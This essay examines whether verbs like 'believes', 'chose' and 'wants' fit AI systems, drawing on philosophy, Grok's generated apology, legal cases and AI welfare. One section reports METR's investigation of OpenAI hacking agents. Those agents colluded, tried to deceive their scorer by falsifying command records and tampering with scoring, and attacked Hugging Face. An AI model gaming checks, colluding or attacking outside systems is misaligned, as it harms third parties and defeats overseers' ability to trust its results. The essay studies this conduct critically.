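When Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, the philosopher Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are only useful fictions, since the Earth and the Moon are not really points. Dretske objected that they are perfectly real. Smith and Dretske agreed about the physics, so no measurement would have settled their disagreement.

David Chalmers proposed in 2025 that researchers look for "generalised propositional attitudes". A propositional attitude is a state such as believing or hoping that it will rain. The generalised version leaves out features that belong only to human beliefs and desires, so a machine could have it without a mind like ours. Chalmers wants researchers to develop methods for recording a system's attitudes over time, such as which statements it treats as likely and which goals it is pursuing.

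A defender of Chalmers can argue that a generalised belief may explain a model's behaviour just as a belief explains a person's, and that this is often all we need. This is a reply to the objection that Chalmers has changed the subject from belief to something else with a similar name. Whether a model can feel disappointed is a separate question. Goldstein and Levinstein note that our present concept of belief may give no definite answer for language models. If so, a new concept would be an improvement rather than a way to avoid the question.

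### A coding agent and a double charge

The theories have different implications for coding agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them edit files and run tests. Goldstein and Levinstein say it seems natural to describe such a system as having beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's request, and a plan. They also see three complications: the user supplies the goal, each session may start without memory of earlier ones, and the agent's behaviour may reflect a mix of influences from its training and instructions rather than a single set of priorities.

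Suppose an online shop has charged some customers twice, and its owner asks a coding agent to fix the problem. The agent writes that the fault is probably in the payment file. It opens that file, adds a test, finds the error and corrects it. An engineer could have predicted each step by assuming that the agent believed the fault was there and wanted to stop the double charges.

Researchers then examine the network and find many small associations between words in the owner's message, the names of files and the agent's earlier text. Together these usually lead to sensible steps. The researchers find no single state that represents the fault as being in the payment code. Did the agent believe that the fault was there?

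| View | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Yes | The belief predicts the agent's behaviour, and many small causes can produce a real pattern |
| McCarthy | Yes, if it tells the engineer what it would tell her about a human programmer | The ascription is then legitimate, and it is useful for predicting the next step |
| Representationalism | No | No internal state represents where the fault is |
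| Cappelen and Dever | Yes | The agent stated where the fault was and acted on it |
| Chalmers | Undecided | It depends on whether a generalised belief can be spread over many associations |
| Fictionalism | Not literally | The belief is part of a useful pretence |
| Shanahan | Not on this evidence, but the case is stronger than for a chat model alone | The agent can test its claim and revise it |

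Most of these verdicts apply a theory to a case that its defenders did not discuss. The engineer could learn more by renaming the payment file "module7" and running the agent again. A programmer who believed that the payment code was at fault would read the files until she found that code. If the agent edits the wrong file, the representationalist will not be surprised, and Dennett will have less reason to ascribe the belief, because it no longer predicts what the agent does. If the agent finds the right file under every new name, the belief will predict its actions better, but the representationalist will still deny that the agent has the belief unless researchers find the missing state.

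## What follows from saying that a network "chose"

Suppose the engineer tells the shop's owner that the coding agent chose to look for the double charges in the payment file. The owner might draw four different conclusions:

- **Prediction:** the agent will look there again if a similar fault turns up.
- **Explanation:** it opened that file because it had worked out that the fault was there.
- **Responsibility:** if the repair goes wrong, the agent is to blame, and not the engineer or the company that sells it.
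- **Moral status:** the agent has preferences, and people ought to take them into account.

None of these follows from the word "chose" alone, because in its weakest sense it means only that the agent opened one of several files it could have opened.

To predict what the agent will do, the owner needs a record of similar cases. If the agent had a 60% chance of opening the payment file first, it would start somewhere else in about four runs out of ten. To explain what it did, he needs to know what would have changed its behaviour. An agent that always opens the first file on the list is easy to predict, but it would be false to say it opened that file because it had worked out where the fault was. Responsibility for harm depends on who had a duty to prevent it and could have done so. The agent itself could be to blame only if it can answer for its actions, and Keshet denies that language models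 can. Deciding whether the agent has moral status requires a theory of what makes something matter for its own sake.

We already separate these conclusions when we talk about animals. A dog may choose to bite the postman and leave the neighbour alone. Its owner can predict this and explain it by the dog's fear of uniforms. Most people think the dog's suffering matters, but they hold its owner responsible for the damage.

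### The apology that Grok generated

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of women and girls. When Reuters asked xAI for comment, the company sent its stock reply, "legacy media lies". A post from Grok's account on the social network X expressed deep regret over an image of two young girls, blamed "a failure in safeguards" and said that xAI was reviewing the matter.

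According to Ball's *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (2026), Reuters apparently took the post for a company statement, and other outlets adapted its story. *Newsweek* reported that Grok had apologised, and *The Guardian* wrote in a subheading that xAI was working to improve its systems. But xAI had issued no such statement. A user had told Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened", according to Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026). Others asked for "a defiant non-apology", and Grok produced that too. In its official response, X's safety team blamed users for their prompts and did not apologise for how Grok worked, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

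The outlets that attributed the apology to xAI named the wrong speaker. "Grok apologises" names the right source but is still misleading, because we expect a person who apologises sincerely to try not to do it again. Printing an apology changed neither Grok's weights nor xAI's safeguards, so it gave no reason to expect Grok or xAI to behave differently. The user's request explains the regretful tone, since Grok produced the opposite tone when asked for it.

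Ball says that the post contained no information, because Grok cannot investigate anything. That is slightly too strong, since a chatbot with a search tool can look up what people have written about an incident. But only someone with inside knowledge of xAI could confirm that the company was reviewing its safeguards, and nothing suggests that Grok had such knowledge. Molloy (2026), in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, concludes that a journalist who needs a company's statement has to ask the company.

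Ball found a similar mistake in a lawsuit. The publishers Hachette and Cengage accused Google of training its Gemini model on copyrighted books. In their complaint, they say that Gemini "confirmed" that the details it gave about N. K. Jemisin's novel *The Fifth Season* came from its training data. A person usually knows whether she has read a book, but a model has no access to its training text after training, so its "confirmation" is weak evidence. Long, exact quotations from the novel would be much better evidence, because a model could hardly produce them unless it had been given the text at some point.

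### Wishful mnemonics

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against the misleading names, such as "UNDERSTAND", that programmers liked to give parts of their programs. He called them wishful mnemonics, and held that a programmer who uses one is begging the question "until proven innocent". He recommended calling the same code "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it performed some part of understanding.

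*Truly Part of You* gives one of Drew McDermott's examples, in which a program might store the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking two labels, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If we rename the second label G1073, the program contains only the statement that HAPPINESS is a G1073, which tells us almost nothing, because the knowledge was in the reader's head.

Nobody writes labels like these into a trained network, but researchers do label what they find there, and some of their labels pass McDermott's test. If we rename the "rabbit" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku "G0034", it is still true that suppressing G0034 at the line break made the model end its line with a different word. Other descriptions do worse, such as "the model reconsidered". This may mean only that the word "wait" appeared in the model's chain of thought, and such words turned out to be weak evidence that the answer was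 still open.

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, quote McDermott but go further. They object to several ways of talking about these systems:

- Verbs of thought, such as "think", "recognize" and "understand", suggest that a system works as a human mind does and hide its limitations.
- Verbs of communication, such as "told" and "lied", imply that it understands the exchange and wants to take part in it.
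- Sentences with the system as their subject, such as "ChatGPT helps the students", leave out the people who built it and those who use it.

Some writers recommend describing what people use a system to do, and saying what it is "good for" rather than "good at". The philosopher Moti Mizrahi, writing in the Los Angeles Times, similarly suggests that users stop asking a chatbot "Why did you say that?" and ask "How was that generated?" The second question would have helped the journalists who quoted Grok, because the answer was that a user had prompted the statement.

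*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) cites studies that link seeing a system as human-like with misplaced trust in it and inflated expectations of what it can do. However, people may see a system as human-like because of its name, its voice or its use of "I", so these studies don't show how much harm a reporter does by writing "decided". Bender and Inie also mention research in which people associated the term "artificial intelligence" with more competence than "decision support systems". That research is closer to their point, though it concerns a noun rather than a verb such as "decided".

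McDermott thought that a researcher could justify using a word by showing that the program does what the word implies. Bender and Inie instead treat the mental verbs as false from the start, and say that a system does not even "actually answer your questions". The experiments on chess and Sokoban networks attempt to justify words such as "plan", and a rule against the words would not settle whether they succeeded. The rule would also stop sceptics from saying that a network only recognises patterns, because "recognize" is on Bender and Inie's list.

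### What seemed to motivate OpenAI's agents

The most serious objection to avoiding mental verbs is that we may miss real regularities in what a system does. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test. OpenAI was using its agents to measure hacking skill, and nobody was using them to attack Hugging Face, so a vocabulary that describes only people's purposes would leave out the attack itself.

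METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the episode. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. Each agent had been told to break into a piece of software through a specific weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag as proof. This was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40% of the targets, because the weakness could not be exploited in the required way.

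Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they wrote that the automatic scorer would check the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained improperly. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. Instead, the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other runs that would show how the scorer worked.

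METR concludes that the attack seemed to be mainly about understanding the scorer, and not about stealing answers. Part of the evidence comes from the agents' chains of thought. METR had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and mark every reason that each seemed to have:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
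| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had both reasons, so these figures do not show that the scorer mattered more than the answers. When METR's AI systems had to pick one main reason for each agent, they named the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail. It also found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the analysis, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. About 5% of the agents involved also ran on that model.

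Chains of thought can also contain invented reasons, so the agents' actions are better evidence. They tried to swap the target software for an easier version, falsify the record of their commands and tamper with the scoring. These different methods would all help an agent get past a scorer that checked how it had found the flag. Agents also warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flags, which would make little sense if they were only collecting answers. Some risked ending their own runs to find out how the scorer worked.

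But it's less clear that every agent that joined the attack had this motive. METR says that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help, and that many took up whatever work was already under way. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. Some may have joined because others asked them to, and written down a reason already circulating on the message board.

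A direct test would give new agents the same impossible tasks but tell half of them, convincingly, that the scorer checks only the flag. If METR is right about the motive, the agents told this should submit the calculated flag and leave Hugging Face alone. METR could not run this test on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has separately proposed that investigators of such incidents ask how an agent would behave in other circumstances and which training runs reinforced the behaviour. Neither question was within the scope of this investigation.

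A report without motives could list the commands, times and servers, which would help Hugging Face close the gaps in its security. But because it would leave out the agents' false belief about the scorer, it would not explain why agents with a passing answer went on to attack another company. It also would not show that OpenAI could reduce the risk of a repeat by removing impossible tasks and telling agents how it scores them.

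Bender and Inie could reply that we can state the connection without the word "belief". We could write that the agents' text repeatedly contained a false sentence about the scorer, and that their commands would make sense if that sentence were true. This is accurate and loses nothing important. But it describes a state that does much of what a belief does, so it passes McDermott's test with the name removed. We lose the connection only if we use a vaguer description, such as "the system generated harmful output".

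### Who answers for a decision

Saying that an agent had a motive does not mean it is to blame, but critics of mental verbs worry that readers will infer blame anyway. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* says that responsibility looks more ambiguous when we say a system "decided" than when we say a company configured, tested and deployed a model with known limitations.

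Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that AI systems do not decide, given what the word means. He holds that deciding implies an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a possible alternative, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility, and that AI systems have none of these. But a system can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. Othello-GPT has an internal representation of the board that affects its moves, and nobody thinks it is responsible for them. If we group the conditions as Rehak does, evidence for one will look like evidence for all of them, which is the confusion he wants to prevent.

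A law can say that an AI system generates decisions without placing legal duties on the system. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The Act treats a decision as a kind of output and places its duties on the companies and people who develop, sell or use the system.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. One exception is when the person has given explicit consent, but she can still contest the result and demand that a human step in. If only a conscious being could make a decision, no decision could be based solely on automated processing,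 and Article 22 would never apply.

In 2023 the EU's highest court applied the article to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The judges considered the score's effect on the applicant and did not need to decide whether SCHUFA's software had weighed her case.

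A Canadian case shows that a company gains little by treating its software as a separate agent. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the reply, customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt booked flights to Toronto and back, applied for the reduction, and learned that the airline did not allow applications after travel. The correct rule was on another page of the website, which the chatbot's reply had linked to.

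In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website. He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

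Rivers did not need to decide whether the chatbot understood the question or chose its answer. Even if it had done both, Air Canada would probably have lost, because companies are normally liable for what their employees tell customers in the course of their work. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. Its reasoning is easier to apply to a wrong answer on a company's website than to harm the company could hardly have foreseen. In harder cases, a court may have to ask what the developer knew, what the user asked for and which of them could have prevented the harm. An accurate account of what the system was pursuing can help answer these questions, because it affects what the developer could have expected.

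People also use the verb to praise. METR reports that one agent "decided not to participate" after describing the attack on Hugging Face as malicious. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* asked for the agent's name, so that "virtuous agents are honored and remembered". Such praise needs the same support as blame. The agent's refusal is some evidence that it responded to a moral reason, but one refusal does not show that it would do so reliably, or that it understands the reason as one it should live by.

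### Whether a chooser matters morally

The LessWrong reader treated the agent as a moral agent, something that can have duties and deserve praise or blame. A moral patient is something that others can have duties to. A baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent, so an AI system could in principle matter morally even if nobody could hold it responsible for anything.

Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, consider two ways in which an AI system might become a moral patient. It might be conscious, or it might have what they call robust agency. The argument from agency has two premises, and they claim only that there is a realistic chance that both are true:

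1. Robust agency is enough to make something a moral patient.
2. Some features that computers can have are enough for robust agency, and some AI systems will soon have them.

They distinguish three levels of robust agency, each of which adds a possible reason for moral concern:

- **Intentional agency** is the ability to set and pursue goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. If satisfying a being's desires makes its life go better, such an agent could have interests.
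- **Reflective agency** adds the ability to endorse or reject one's own beliefs and desires. On some views, this makes them one's own in a further sense.
- **Rational agency** adds the ability to judge whether one's attitudes and actions are justified, and to adopt principles. In Kant's tradition, this commands respect.

Selecting an output is not enough to reach any of these levels. Even the chess program, which compares moves, would need beliefs and desires to reach the first. Long and colleagues say that today's language agents have some of the key properties of robust agency and that developers are working to add more, but they do not claim that these agents have robust agency.

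The premise that agency is enough to make something a moral patient is more disputed. Long and colleagues acknowledge that many philosophers think only conscious beings can be moral patients. They reply that satisfying or frustrating a desire may benefit or harm someone who never experiences the result. For example, some philosophers think we wrong a dead woman if we break a promise to look after her garden. But a critic can answer that she was conscious when she formed the desire, so the example doesn't show that desires matter in something that never feels anything.

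Other critics doubt that a computer could have agency of the relevant kind. Long and colleagues cite Jaeger and colleagues (2024), who argue that agency requires biology, and also note the view that nothing can have beliefs or desires unless it feels like something to have them. If that view is right, intentional agency would require consciousness, so agency would not be a separate route to moral status.

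Without that extra assumption, agency does not entail consciousness. Long and colleagues define intentional agency by what mental states do. Some represent how things are, others represent how things ought to be or what to do, and together they turn perceptions into behaviour. A system could meet this description without feeling anything, just as we can say the chess program compares moves without supposing that it enjoys winning. Agency may still be evidence of consciousness. Many theories hold that the ability to model one's own thinking matters for both consciousness and decision-making, so a system built to decide well might become conscious as a side effect.

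Long and colleagues give a toy example of how such uncertainties combine. Suppose there is a 25% chance that sentience is enough for moral status, a 25% chance that certain computations are enough for sentience, and a 25% chance that AI systems will soon perform them. If these chances are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%. In a similar calculation for agency, a sentence such as "the model chose the train" would change the result very little, because it is no evidence about whether agency is enough for moral status and only weak evidence that the model has desires.

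### What each verb requires

To use these verbs accurately, writers can match each one to the evidence they have. The table lists a standard for each verb, based on the tests and theories already described, though some philosophers would set stricter or looser ones.

| Verb | Evidence it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Selects | The system produces one of several possible outputs | Whether anything evaluated the options |
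| Looks ahead | Changing the representation of a later step changes an earlier output | Whether the system considered an alternative |
| Deliberates | It represents two or more options and evaluates them, and changing an evaluation can change the output | Where its standard of evaluation came from |
| Chooses for the outcome | Its output changes when the outcome loses its value, without further training | Whether it can reflect on its choice |
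| Decides at a certain point | The answer could still change before that point, but later changes to the reasoning rarely alter it | Whether the reasons it gives are the real ones |
| Believes | It treats a claim as true across different wordings and tasks, and acts accordingly | Whether a single internal state represents the claim |
| Wants | It finds new ways to reach a goal when old ones fail, and gives up other things for it | Whether the goal belongs to the network, a character or the user, and whether failure harms it |
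| Acts for a reason | Removing the reason changes the behaviour, but irrelevant changes do not | Whether it recognises the reason as a reason, and whether it is answerable |
| Intends | Its plan survives irrelevant pressure, rules out conflicting steps and guides later ones | Whether it is responsible or conscious |

A case can fit one row without fitting the rows before it. For example, a fire commander who immediately orders his crew out of a building intends to get them out, although he may not have deliberated.

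By these standards, Grok's apology is evidence only of selection. METR has better grounds for saying that many of OpenAI's agents wanted information about the scorer, because they kept finding new ways to look for it and some gave up their own chance of success. METR has not shown that the underlying model would want the same thing on a different task, or if nobody else on the message board were looking for it.
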